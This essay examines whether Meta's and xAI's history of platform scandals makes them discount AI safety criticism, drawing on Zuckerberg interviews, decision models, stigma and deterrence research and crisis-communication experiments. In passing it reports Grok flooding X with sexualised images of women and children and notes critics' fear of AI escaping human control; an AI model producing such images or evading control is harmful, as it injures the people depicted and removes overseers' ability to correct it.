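# Whether past platform scandals have made Meta and X less responsive to AI safety criticism

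## The companies, their scandals and the AI safety critics

Meta and xAI are American developers of large AI models. Meta also runs Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the same corporate group as the social network X, formerly Twitter. Both companies came to advanced AI after years of public scandal about them or their platforms, mostly over personal data, misinformation and moderation (deciding which posts and accounts to remove). One hypothesis is that this history makes them less responsive when researchers complain about the safety of their AI, because managers who have been through several rounds of bad publicity learn that it passes. The opposite view is that a bad record makes each new complaint more damaging. Testing either view requires knowing who was in charge during each scandal and what the new critics want.

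### Meta, X and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook in 2004 and took it public in 2012. He kept shares with ten votes each, which still give him a majority of the votes. The company opened an AI research laboratory in 2013, well before its worst scandals, and renamed itself Meta in October 2021. In February 2023 it released the first of its Llama language models. Outsiders could download Llama's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run the model on their own machines, where Meta could not monitor its use.

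Musk offered to buy Twitter in April 2022 and completed the purchase, for $44 billion, on 27 October. In March 2023 he founded xAI with eleven researchers. Twitter became X that July, and in November xAI released Grok, a chatbot that it built into X. xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its stock-market listing.

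SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June 2026 and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). In July xAI became SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), and in October Musk announced another name change. The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence* linked that change to President Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence". The older names, X for the platform and xAI for the developer, are still the clearest.

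In its prospectus, SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, nearly all through shares with ten votes each. That makes SpaceX a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, and it told investors it meant to use the resulting exemptions from certain governance requirements. So at both firms one man can outvote all the other shareholders combined. A critic who wants a change has to persuade Zuckerberg or Musk, or find somebody with power over them, such as a regulator, a court or a large customer.

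If xAI has learned anything from past scandals, that knowledge now rests mostly with Musk, because all eleven of his co-founders had left by the end of March 2026. Bloomberg Government reported that a shareholder group complained to the US securities regulator that the listing papers did not mention the departures.

### The platform scandals

Meta's main scandals fall within about five years.

- 2016–2017, Russian interference. Russian operatives posing as Americans ran Facebook pages and bought advertisements around the 2016 US presidential election. Facebook told Congress in October 2017 that as many as 126 million users might have seen their posts.
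- March 2018, Cambridge Analytica. Newspapers revealed that this political consultancy had obtained the data of Facebook users through a personality-quiz app. Early reports put the number of users at 50 million; Vanian (2018), in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits ‘Huge Mistake’ But Will Not Step Down*, reported the company's own revised figure of up to 87 million.
- 2018, Myanmar. United Nations investigators found that Facebook had helped to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority, whom the army drove out of the country in 2017. In November 2018 the company accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.
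- September–October 2021, the Haugen documents. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal files to the *Wall Street Journal* and to Congress. They included the company's own research in which some teenage girls reported that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. The company answered that the coverage misread the research.

Zuckerberg first responded by accepting blame. At a press briefing in April 2018, Vanian reported, he called the failure to think about abuse "a huge mistake" and said it was his. He also outlined plans to work with news organisations to check articles before major elections, tighten limits on the data that outside apps could collect, and increase security staff to 20,000 by the end of the year. Nobody had lost a job over Cambridge Analytica, and he intended to stay in his.

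Platformer's *Mark Zuckerberg’s 20-year mistake* points out that Meta spent heavily as well as apologizing. It gave $280 million to the Oversight Board, which hears appeals of disputed moderation decisions, and invested heavily in moderators and counterterrorism. Congress held hearings but passed no national law to regulate the company. By 2024, however, the Federal Trade Commission was suing to break it up, and dozens of states were pursuing laws to keep young people off social media. In September of that year, Zuckerberg said on the *Acquired* podcast that he regretted having accepted other people's view of what his company was responsible for, though he acknowledged that there was plenty it had needed to fix.

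Twitter's record divides at Musk's purchase, and the two halves have rather little in common. Under the earlier management:

- 2016–2017. Russian operatives used Twitter as well as Facebook around the US election.
- October 2020. Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden, the son of a presidential candidate. Jack Dorsey, then chief executive, later called this a mistake.
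- January 2021. The company banned Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol.
- August 2022. Peiter Zatko, its former head of security, publicly accused it of misleading regulators about how well it protected its systems.

Under Musk:

- November 2022. Musk dismissed about half of the staff, moderators among them, and let Trump and other banned users back. Several large advertisers paused their spending.
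- November 2023. Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. IBM, Apple and Disney stopped advertising, and he told departing advertisers from a conference stage, with an obscenity, where they could go. X sued Media Matters, a non-profit that had reported advertisements appearing beside pro-Nazi posts.
- August 2024. X sued a trade association of advertisers, alleging an illegal boycott.
- Late 2025 and early 2026. Grok produced a flood of sexualised images of women and children on X, which brought scrutiny from around the world, as The Jerusalem Post reported. This was as much an AI scandal as a platform one.

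X's advertising revenue was $1.8 billion in 2025, according to Social Media Today, less than half of Twitter's in 2022.

Twitter's scandals before Musk bought it in October 2022 can hardly have taught him that a company survives its critics, because he was one of them. He often said that Twitter removed too much, and he dismissed its top executives as soon as the purchase went through. Anything he learned about outlasting public anger at a platform came after the purchase, and xAI existed within five months of it. He had survived a different kind of controversy in 2018, when he settled with the securities regulator over his posts about taking Tesla private and gave up the chairmanship of Tesla's board but stayed on as chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, has run Meta through all of its scandals. Before considering how either company behaved, the idea that surviving scandals hardens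 a company therefore fits Meta better than xAI.

### The critics and what they ask for

The AI safety critics think that advanced AI could do severe damage, for instance by helping somebody make a biological weapon or by escaping human control, and they press developers to prepare for it. Some are academics, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Others work at non-profits such as METR, which tests what new models can do. Researchers at rival laboratories also raise complaints. In July 2025 staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, who knew the subject well but also worked for competitors, publicly objected when xAI released Grok 4 without publishing an account of its safety tests.

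The critics most often ask developers for a system card, a document released with a model that reports its safety tests and known risks (some developers call it a model card). They also ask for a safety framework, a policy published in advance that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. With both documents, an outsider can compare what a company promised with what it did for a particular model. The critics also want outside testing, so that the developer is not the only judge of its own product, and answers to their questionnaires about internal practices that no public document covers.

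The fullest catalogue of such requests is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its July 2026 edition used 37 indicators:

| Area | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 |
| Current harms | 9 |
| Risk assessment | 6 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 |
| Existential safety | 4 |
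| Governance and accountability | 4 |

"Existential safety" here concerns plans for keeping control of systems far more capable than today's. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven reviewers gave the grades, working mainly from public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, along with a survey of the companies. Five of the nine companies, including Meta, completed the survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. The participation of five companies was a first in the previous edition, which Cumming (2025) announced for the institute. Between the two editions Meta rose in the ranking and xAI fell.

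A company can ignore these critics for reasons unrelated to its past, including disagreement with their standards. Axios noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries, so a sceptical executive may regard the Index as advocacy rather than impartial assessment. Mistral, a French developer, told the same outlet that the Index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, since customers then decide which safety controls to build in. Meta could have made much the same argument about Llama.

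Critics in the platform years made different demands from those of AI safety critics. Politicians, journalists, parents and advertisers wanted certain posts removed or restored, and personal data kept from third parties. They were mostly complaining about harm that had already happened to identifiable people, such as a user whose profile Cambridge Analytica held, a Rohingya family or a girl on Instagram. Most of what AI safety critics fear has not happened yet, and much of what they ask for is evidence. Many of their requests are cheaper to meet. A system card costs far less than 20,000 security staff, though a promise to stop developing a model that fails its tests could cost far more than either. AI safety critics also have less leverage, since few users or advertisers will leave a platform because its owner's safety framework is vague.

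The two kinds of complaint overlap. Nine of the Index's indicators concern present harms, and any critic of Facebook in 2018 would have recognised the problem of sexualised images on X. But a company might well respond to the older kind of criticism, which has identifiable victims, and neglect the newer kind, so how it handled one is only a rough guide to how it will handle the other.

### Reputational inoculation

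Reputational inoculation is the suspected effect in which a firm responds less to new public criticism because it has survived earlier scandals. The term is easy to confuse with the inoculation theory that the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s, which holds that people who meet a weak version of an argument, and see it answered, become harder to persuade when they meet the strong version. Reputational inoculation concerns a company's behavior rather than an audience's beliefs, and the earlier criticism need not be weak. Facebook, for example, faced strong criticism over Myanmar and largely accepted it.

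Discounting would mean that a firm's managers give a criticism less weight in their decisions than they would have without the scandal history. Outsiders cannot see this happen, but they can see how the firm responds. Two possible responses are concession and defiance. A concession is a change in conduct or disclosure that a critic asked for, whether or not the firm announces it. Defiance is publicly rejecting or mocking a criticism instead of answering it or conceding.

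A company's public statements and actions don't by themselves show how much criticism influenced it. An owner may mock a complaint in public and have his engineers fix the fault the same week. A firm may publish a safety framework to obey a law or reassure a customer, rather than because researchers asked for one. Silence is even harder to interpret, since it could come from contempt, a lack of staff, or a lawyer's advice.

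The question is therefore whether the same firm, with the same owner and products, would respond more to AI safety criticism if it had no history of scandal. Suppose critics make ten requests and the firm grants four. If it would have granted six with a clean record, its history accounts for two of the six refusals, and the other four have some other cause. Attributing all six to its history would overstate the effect threefold. Failure to answer the survey could easily be misread in the same way. xAI did not answer, which seems to fit the hypothesis, but neither did Mistral or DeepSeek, which have never run a social network.

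Nobody can observe how Meta or X would respond to AI safety criticism without their past scandals. The usual substitute is to look at the same company before its scandals, but that isn't possible here. Meta released its first Llama model after all four of the scandals listed above, so it has never faced today's criticism of its models without them. xAI was founded after Musk bought Twitter. The remaining options are to compare the two companies with other developers and to examine particular criticisms to see what, if anything, led the company to act.

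## The view that past scandals taught the firms to discount criticism

The best evidence for this view is *The Mark Zuckerberg Interview* (2024), which the business podcast Acquired recorded in front of about 6,000 people in San Francisco on 10 September. Near the start, Zuckerberg joked that he might have to come back and apologise for what he was about to say, then took it back, saying "I don't apologize anymore." Later a host asked which criticism of the company he thought most legitimate, and his answer is a rare first-hand account of what someone in his position learned from years of scandal.

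### What Zuckerberg said he had learned

He recalled that public feeling about the company was favourable in almost every month before 2016, and unfavourable for a long time after that year's election. He thought this was an ordinary corporate crisis, in which a company should take responsibility for the whole problem, including the parts that aren't its fault, and then fix it. He now thinks it was a political crisis. Some critics wanted the problem fixed, but others wanted somebody to blame and responded to each admission with, in his paraphrase, "let me kick you for more stuff".

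He compared the damage from the political miscalculation with that from the company's stock-market flotation in 2012, when its value halved while engineers rewrote its mobile apps. He described the earlier episode as a year-and-a-half mistake and the political miscalculation as a 20-year one, and he expected the brand to need about ten more years to reach where it might have been otherwise. He said the company should have been clearer about which problems it had a part in, and should push back harder on unfounded allegations. He also said several times that it had got many things wrong.

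Casey Newton, who had covered Facebook through its worst years, guessed in Platformer that Zuckerberg had lost faith in contrition because it had gained him very little with the public. In the week of the interview, 42 state attorneys general endorsed a plan to make Meta put warning labels on its products. Yet the company had more users than ever, and its shares were near their highest price. Newton worried that Meta was just as powerful as before but would now be less sensitive to criticism.

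Newton's account contains two separate ideas, that the scandals did Meta little harm and that apologising gained it little. Zuckerberg asserted only the second. He expected to spend 20 years repairing a mistake that he thought he had made worse by accepting too much blame, so he didn't regard the damage as small. There are traces of the first idea in the interview, though, because he had at least learned how much damage the company could withstand. He told the hosts that 20 years "isn't that bad" in the grand scheme of things. He also called the halving of the company's value "quaint" beside a later fall of about 80%, which he put down to his own heavy investments and an unexpected recession.

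Zuckerberg repeated the argument in January 2025 while withdrawing one of the old concessions, Meta's American fact-checking programme. He announced its end in a video on 7 January and appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast on 10 January, according to The Zuckerberg Files' *Zuckerberg Announces End of Fact-Checking Program* (2025). In the video, quoted by Indicator, he said that Meta had tried in good faith to meet concerns about misinformation and that the fact-checkers had destroyed more trust than they created. He told Rogan that after 2016 he gave "too much deference" to people in the media who blamed misinformation for Trump's victory, as Mediaite's *‘I Was Ill-Prepared’* reported. He also compared the fact-checking process to "something out of 1984", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg on Rogan* (2025).

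Indicator objected that Meta had eight years of data that could have shown whether the fact-checkers were biased, and that Zuckerberg published none of it. In September he had promised to resist only allegations that lacked a factual basis. If he doesn't check which allegations those are, he will soon be resisting valid criticism too.

Others explained Meta's January decision to end fact-checking without referring to past scandals. *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, thought the decision mainly reflected American political concerns. In *Rogan Misses The Mark* (2025), Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt pointed to two earlier threats. Trump had talked of imprisoning Zuckerberg for life, and Brendan Carr, about to become the chief communications regulator, had threatened to remove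 Meta's legal protection for what its users post. If Masnick is right, Meta was conceding to a more dangerous critic, which makes the decision a poor example of a company that has learned to wait out criticism.

Zuckerberg did not stop admitting fault altogether. In 2024, the year of the interview, he apologised in Congress to families who blamed social media for the tragedies in their lives, according to Fortune (2026). TRT World's *Facing jury, Zuckerberg admits slow action on child protection* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he told a Los Angeles jury, about Meta's slowness to identify users under 13, "I always wish that we could have gotten there sooner". In June 2026 he admitted mistakes to his staff after cutting 8,000 jobs and moving another 7,000 people to AI work, according to *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'* (Small, 2026). Remarks to a jury are weak evidence of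 anybody's private attitude. But he still expressed regret to Congress, a jury and employees, who can all hurt Meta in ways that a newspaper columnist or an AI safety researcher can't.

### Four ways a history of scandal could weaken criticism

The simplest possibility is that leaders learn from scandals that the losses are small. A chief executive who fears a scandal will ruin the company, and then sees it survive, fears the next one less. A new chief executive would have different memories, so this explanation fits Zuckerberg better than Musk.

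A company may also discount criticism because it has little reputation left to lose, even if past scandals taught it nothing. The economist Eric Rasmusen argued in 1996 that shaming offenders works well and costs society little, as long as they still have a good name to protect. He was writing about convicted criminals, and thought a tenth conviction added almost nothing to the shame of the first nine. A company that most people already distrust could be in the same position when somebody criticises its AI. Meta doesn't behave as though it had reached that point. At the Los Angeles trial, lawyers asked Zuckerberg about internal advice that he should come across as "authentic" and not "robotic", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). His ten-year plan for the brand also suggests that he thinks its reputation is worth restoring, and fresh scandals over AI would set that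 effort back.

Investors, customers and journalists may come to expect less of a company, so another bad story doesn't surprise them and they react less to it. The company benefits from this even if its managers don't notice, but they will change their behaviour only if they do.

Finally, the people who minded how the companies behaved may have left. Employees can object from inside, and once they leave, executives hear fewer objections even if their own view of criticism hasn't changed. The same goes for users who closed their accounts. At X, Musk caused much of this himself by dismissing about half of the staff within weeks of taking over. This explanation fits Meta less well. The jury that heard Zuckerberg's regret about underage users also heard about complaints from inside the company, so at least some of the people who minded had stayed long enough to complain.

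His memo of June 2026 suggests that employees still have some influence over him. He promised no more company-wide layoffs that year, and Meta planned larger budgets for staff events and a more balanced ratio of managers to employees in its AI engineering unit. An AI safety complaint that Meta's own engineers take up may therefore have more effect than the same complaint from a university.

These explanations lead to different expectations. If Zuckerberg has learned that scandals pass, one that did serious damage should change his mind quickly. If Meta has little reputation left, better publicity would make it more careful again, because it would have more to lose. If the employees who minded criticism have left, neither a damaging scandal nor better publicity would make much difference until the company hired people like them.

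### How surviving could change a manager's decision

A simple calculation shows why a sensible manager might become less responsive without becoming more callous. Suppose he starts with no idea how often scandals do lasting harm, so every rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely (a uniform prior). The average of those rates is 1/2, so he gives the first scandal a 1/2 chance of doing lasting harm. After *n* scandals that did no lasting harm, he should lower that chance to 1/(*n* + 2) for the next one, by Laplace's rule of succession.

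Suppose the company would lose 40, in whatever units it uses, if it suffered lasting harm, and would lose 10 by conceding to the critics, which would remove the danger. Refusing to concede brings no certain loss but risks losing 40.

| Harmless scandals so far | Expected chance of lasting harm | Expected cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 20 | Concede |
| 1 | 1/3 | 13.3 | Concede |
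| 2 | 1/4 | 10 | No difference |
| 3 | 1/5 | 8 | Refuse |
| 6 | 1/8 | 5 | Refuse |

The manager concedes at the start, when refusing would bring an average loss of 20. After six harmless scandals, the average loss from refusing has fallen to 5, so he refuses, even if the critics make the same request with equally good arguments. Three harmless scandals are enough to change his decision.

But the conclusion would not hold if one of the six scandals had done lasting harm. The expected chance of such harm would then be 2/8, the loss from refusing would be back to 10, and the leader would have no reason to prefer either course. By his own account, Zuckerberg has had at least one episode that did lasting harm, so he is an awkward example of a leader who has learned that scandals do little damage, though people often use him as one.

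A larger difficulty is that AI accidents may not resemble platform scandals. Suppose the manager thinks AI trouble is equally likely to follow the old pattern, with a 1/8 chance of lasting harm, or to be something new, for which he falls back on his starting estimate of 1/2. The overall chance is the average of the two, 5/16, and refusing brings an expected loss of 12.5, so he should concede. The size of the harm matters too. If a serious AI accident would mean a loss of 400 instead of 40, even a 1/8 chance gives an expected loss of 50, and conceding is clearly better.

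When researchers complain that a company has released a model without a system card, the company risks both bad publicity and harm from dangers it hasn't properly examined. Experience of platform scandals is a reasonable guide to how long the bad publicity will last, but not to whether the model can help somebody make a weapon. A manager who treats the two as one risk will grow more confident that the model is safe each time the publicity fades as expected.

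Survivors have also seen only scandals that companies can survive. Suppose 100 companies each go through six scandals, and each scandal has a 1/4 chance of destroying the company. About 18 companies would remain. Their managers would all have perfect records, so by the formula above they would estimate the danger at 1/8, half its true size. They could correct the error by counting the 82 companies that failed, but those companies no longer have managers to consult. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had survived earlier scandals before it collapsed in 2002 after the Enron fraud.

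### Whether investors punish repeat offenders less

Some evidence from accounting supports the idea that audiences expect less. In *Avoiding the Consequences of Repeated Misconduct*, Moore, Stuart and Pozner (2010) studied American companies that restated their earnings, meaning they announced that profits they had already published were wrong. They argued that a first admission lowers people's expectations of a company, so a later one shocks them less. They called this the licensing effect of stigma, or stigma licence. The idea came partly from interviews in which some former mental patients told researchers they were relieved that other people no longer expected so much of them.

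Moore and colleagues took their cases from two US Government Accountability Office lists, which left out routine corrections. Companies that restate repeatedly probably differ from those that restate once, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Moore and colleagues instead used each company's size, profitability, stock exchange, industry and type of error to estimate how likely it was to restate again. They then paired 141 companies that did, each with one that had seemed about equally likely to but restated only once. Some of the companies that restated once were used in several pairs, so the sample contained 233 companies and 437 announcements.

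For each announcement they calculated the abnormal return, the part of a share's price movement that the general movement of the market doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α and β describe how the share normally moved with the market, and the researchers estimated them from the months before the announcement. They added up the abnormal returns over four trading days, from two days before the announcement to one day after. Shares fell by 5.32% on average at a first restatement (5.29% in their results table) and by 1.95% at later ones. After the researchers controlled for the seriousness of the error, the size of the company and other differences, abnormal returns were still 3.6 percentage points higher at later announcements.

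That is a substantial difference, but it is limited evidence about Meta. It comes from a working paper and concerns false financial accounts, which investors have obvious reasons to care about. Investors also didn't ignore the later restatements, since the shares still fell.

The investors may also have expected the later restatements. Of the 642 companies from which Moore and colleagues drew their pairs, 190, or 30%, restated again. Suppose that investors knew this and that each restatement reduced a company's value by 4.1%. At the first announcement, the shares would fall by 5.3%, which is 4.1% for that restatement plus 1.2% for the 30% chance of another. If the company did restate again, the shares would fall by only 2.9%, because investors had already allowed for part of the loss. On these rough figures, foresight would explain most of the gap between the falls at first and later announcements,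 even if investors had not become more tolerant.

In the same study, companies that had recently hired a chief executive from outside did 4.8 points better than those that had kept the old one, while promoting an insider made no clear difference. Among companies that had kept their chief executive, the advantage of repeat offenders shrank to 2.7 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Meta has had the same chief executive since 2004, so only the 2.7-point figure could apply to it. X has been privately held for most of Musk's ownership and had no share price of its own to fall.

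Moore and colleagues also did not test whether companies behaved worse because the penalty had shrunk. They cite an older survey of nearly 600 large American corporations, 38 of which accounted for 52% of the violations that the authorities charged over two years. Those 38 may have learned that repeat offences carry little penalty, or they may just have been badly run from the beginning. Researchers have kept looking for the effect. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a 2022 journal issue with an article on how stigma can sometimes protect companies from market penalties for misconduct such as greenwashing. But research on the crisis-history effect has found that people blame a company more when it has had earlier crises.

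### Refusing in order to discourage the next critic

In the *Acquired* interview, Zuckerberg complained that conceding brought more demands. A company that believes this may refuse a request even though the criticism hurts, because giving way would encourage the next critic. Such a refusal is deterrence rather than discounting, since the company gives the criticism full weight. But it still counts as reputational inoculation if managers adopted the policy because of what happened to them in earlier scandals.

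Economists worked out the logic for a chain of shops with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open. Starting a price war costs the chain more than sharing the customers would. In the last town, the chain will share because it has no later rivals to deter. The rival in the town before knows this, so a price war there would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. It implies that the chain should never start a price war, although real companies do.

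David Kreps and Robert Wilson, in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), resolved the puzzle by supposing that rivals see a small chance that the chain prefers fighting. Then even a chain that dislikes price wars has a reason to start one early, so that later rivals can't rule out that it prefers them.

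Even a very small doubt can keep a rival away. In Kreps and Wilson's version, if a rival would gain as much from a chain that shares as it would lose to one that fights, it stays away when it thinks the chance of facing the fighting kind is above (1/2)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of towns left, including its own. That threshold is about one in a thousand with ten towns left and rises to one in two in the last town. So a reputation for fighting is worth most when many challengers are still to come, and AI companies can expect critics for as long as they release models.

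Most people who have followed Musk would put the chance that he enjoys a fight higher than one in a thousand. X's lawsuits against Media Matters and the advertisers' association also made it expensive to challenge the company, just as a price war makes it expensive to challenge an established shop. Mockery alone may not have this effect, since a campaigner whom Musk insults may gain publicity and donations. Academics and non-profits that ask for system cards risk mainly their time and perhaps some goodwill at the company, so a refusal gives them little reason to stop asking.

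Whether deterrence is worthwhile depends on how many further demands a concession attracts. Suppose each concession does the company 10 units of harm, while refusing does 15 units once, after which the critics go away. Granting a single demand then does less harm than refusing it. But if granting it leads to more than 0.5 further demands on average, and the company grants those too, the total harm exceeds 15 and refusing is better. If the new demands attract more at the same rate, the total is 10/(1 − *k*), where *k* is the average number of demands that each concession brings, and refusing is better once *k* exceeds one third. However, refusing may provoke the critics to escalate, in which case it does more than 15 units of harm and the case for it weakens.

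Zuckerberg in effect claims that *k* was high for Meta after 2016, but he gave no count, and the historical record doesn't contain one. Critics did ask for more after the company accepted blame for Cambridge Analytica, but the United Nations investigation of Myanmar and the Haugen documents also revealed facts that would have led to new demands whatever Zuckerberg had said in April 2018. Many of the attacks had causes other than Meta's apologies, though people inside the company might have felt that each apology had caused the next attack.

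Research on activists gives little support to a general rule that yielding to critics makes things worse for a company. Mary-Hunter McDonnell, Brayden King and Sarah Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large companies from 1993 to 2009. Companies that activists targeted repeatedly tended to set up committees and issue reports to protect themselves. These measures then made the companies more receptive to later challenges, partly because they gave outsiders more grounds to hold them accountable. Meta's Oversight Board looks like a measure of this kind. The study suggests that repeated criticism can make a company more receptive as well as less, but it doesn't show whether activists prefer to target companies that have yielded before.

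Deterrence and indifference can look the same from outside, because in both cases the critic gets a refusal. The best way to tell them apart is to look for quiet concessions. A company that wants to discourage critics has no reason to leave a dangerous fault in place once nobody is watching, so it may reject a complaint in public and fix the problem a month later as a routine improvement. An indifferent company will leave the fault alone, and it also has no reason to pay lawyers to pursue its critics. Public concessions count against both explanations, and Meta made a small one when it completed the Future of Life Institute's survey.

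Timing helps a little in judging whether a firm made a quiet change in response to criticism. If the change comes soon after the criticism and well before any legal deadline, the criticism is the more likely cause.

Zuckerberg described another response that fits neither pattern well. He told the *Acquired* hosts that an accused company isn't credible when it simply denies the charge, so Meta should support more independent academic research in advance. He had in mind studies that would show social media doesn't cause particular harms. If Meta applied the same policy to AI, it could open its models to outside testers, which is one of the things the safety critics want. It could also collect favourable papers to cite against those critics.

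### The dilemma for critics

Critics with limited time have good reason to focus on developers who listen. If a month's work can get a better safety framework out of one developer and a year's work can get nothing out of another, they should work on the first. But developers can see where critics direct their efforts. A company that answers questionnaires and publishes system cards gives critics more material to criticize, while one that refuses is left alone, which is what a policy of deterring critics was meant to achieve.

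Critics who keep pressing an unresponsive company use up effort that would have brought changes elsewhere, and if the company is indifferent, persistence won't help. So it matters whether the company is refusing out of indifference or to deter critics. A company trying to deter critics does feel the pressure, and it may give in if they show that they won't leave, or if they let it make the change without claiming victory themselves.

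Critics can reduce the problem by judging every developer against the same list, whether or not it cooperates. The AI Safety Index grades companies that ignored its survey on their public record, so xAI can't avoid being ranked by not responding. Critics can also say in advance what would satisfy them, and stop asking for a while when they get it. In the example above, a company should grant a request if doing so leads, on average, to less than half of another one, so this restraint can make conceding less burdensome than refusing. But it is hard to promise on behalf of a movement with many members, some of whom will always want more, and harder in AI because each new model may bring dangers that nobody knew to ask about when the last list was written.

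## The view that a bad record makes new criticism costlier

Many researchers in crisis communication, the study of what companies should say when something goes wrong, expect new criticism to do more harm to a company with a history of scandal than to one with a clean record. If they are right, Meta and xAI have stronger reasons than other AI developers to take safety complaints seriously, and their managers would be wrong to assume that each new complaint will pass like the last one.

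### How earlier crises add to the blame

The best-known account is situational crisis communication theory, developed by the communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs. According to the theory, people who hear of a bad event look for its cause. They blame a company little if an outsider poisoned its products, somewhat more if a machine failed, and most if its managers could have prevented the harm. In *How Theory Informs Practice* (2013), Coombs wrote that a company should first work out which kind of crisis it faces, then check whether it has had earlier crises or a record of treating people badly, since both increase the blame. The more responsibility people assign to the company, the more its reputation suffers and the more it has to offer them. Its options range from denying the problem or playing it down to apologising and paying compensation.

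*The buffering effect of industry-wide crisis history during crisis* (Lee and Kim, 2016) uses BP's 2010 oil spill as its example. Under the theory, BP could have played down the spill as a technical failure if it had no history of similar crises. But BP had also spilled oil at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska, in 2006, and under the theory a company with that history should apologise or compensate people even for an accident.

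Zuckerberg drew the opposite lesson from Meta's scandals, though Coombs would agree with part of it. Coombs warned that an apology can do extra damage when the crisis is minor or when nobody knows yet whether the company was at fault. He also warned that denial makes things worse if the company turns out to be even partly responsible. So Coombs could tell Zuckerberg to stop apologising for other people's faults and still expect him to admit Meta's own.

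The theory changes the manager's calculation from the previous section, where a damaging scandal always meant a loss of 40 and conceding meant a loss of 10. Suppose instead that each past scandal adds 10 to the loss from the next damaging one, because people blame the company more. After six harmless scandals, the chance of damage is still 1/8, but the possible loss is now 100. Refusing then means an average loss of 12.5, so the manager should concede. If each past scandal adds only 5, the possible loss is 70 and the average loss from refusing is 8.75, so he should refuse. Both views can be right about the direction of their effect, and the manager's best choice depends on which effect is larger.

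### What readers thought in experiments

Coombs and his colleague Sherry Holladay tested the theory by describing crises to readers and asking what they thought of the organisation. Readers who knew of similar earlier crises held the organisation more responsible and thought less of it than readers who knew of none. Coombs and Holladay called this the Velcro effect because an old crisis makes a new one stick. Lee and Kim cite several of the pair's studies, including one from 2001.

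Coombs returned to the question in 2004 and found that a history of similar crises increased the threat to an organisation's reputation even when it was the victim of the new crisis or had suffered an accident, according to *Crisis history and hindsight* (Jong and Broekman, 2021). Most of the effect was direct, meaning that readers thought less of the organisation because of its history, whether or not they blamed it more for the new crisis. The theory's claim that past crises hurt reputation by increasing blame therefore explains only part of the effect. Lee and Kim add that his follow-up tests found no effect for product recalls after a technical error.

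In 2006 Coombs and Holladay tested whether a good reputation protects an organisation, an effect known as a halo. They found one only for organisations with very favourable reputations, and by 2013 Coombs was telling practitioners that there was "no real halo". The harm from a bad reputation seems to be greater than the benefit of a good one.

Lee and Kim's own experiment is the closest to Meta's circumstances because it concerned personal data. They analysed answers from 235 American undergraduates, who read that a server fault at an invented online shop had exposed the names, phone numbers and credit-card details of a million customers. Some students had first read that the shop had already suffered significant leaks, and others that it had suffered only a minor one. On a seven-point scale, students who read about the worse record gave the shop an average of 5.52 for blame and 2.99 for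 reputation, compared with 4.87 and 3.68 among the other students. These differences are moderate. If the answers follow a bell curve, a student who had read about the worse record would blame the shop more than a student from the other group about 65 times in 100.

The students also read about the shop's competitors. When leaks were common across the trade, they blamed the shop less (4.95 instead of 5.43) but didn't think any better of it. Lee and Kim had predicted the opposite, and afterwards suggested that people who know a problem is widespread attribute it to the industry. If the two effects simply add together, leaks across the industry would cancel about three quarters of the extra blame caused by the shop's own record. Meta and xAI could benefit in the same way if several AI developers have similar accidents.

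Eaddy and Jin (2018), in *Crisis history tellers matter*, tested with 174 undergraduates whether it matters who tells people about an organisation's past. The students could become angrier when the media supplied a bad history, but a good history did not protect the organisation.

These experiments measure the opinions of readers, mostly students, about fictional companies, so the participants had no accounts to close or money to withdraw. The researchers also didn't observe managers, who might not notice a difference of two thirds of a point in public opinion or might decide that it didn't matter. In most of these studies, the old and new crises were also similar. Repeated leaks suggest that a company can't protect data, but a missing system card has little in common with Cambridge Analytica except that both involve Meta.

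### The two Boeing crashes

Jong and Broekman looked for the effect in a real case, the two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. For the month after each crash, they compared Boeing's press releases with what airlines, pilots, regulators and bereaved families told the *New York Times*. They found 48 articles with usable reactions and rated each reaction positive, neutral or negative.

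Most reactions to the first crash were neutral. Boeing said that it was confident in the aircraft and that its manuals already covered what pilots should do. After the second crash, reactions turned mostly negative, and people began to see the first crash as preventable rather than as an accident. Relatives of the Lion Air passengers now said the company had failed to learn. Boeing's earlier denial made this worse because it hadn't left open the possibility of a fault in the aircraft.

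The effect of history is hard to separate from the effect of evidence here. When a new model crashes twice in five months, anyone has good reason to suspect a common fault, so the change of opinion needn't reflect prejudice against Boeing. Jong and Broekman used a single newspaper and did not compare Boeing with a manufacturer that had a clean record.

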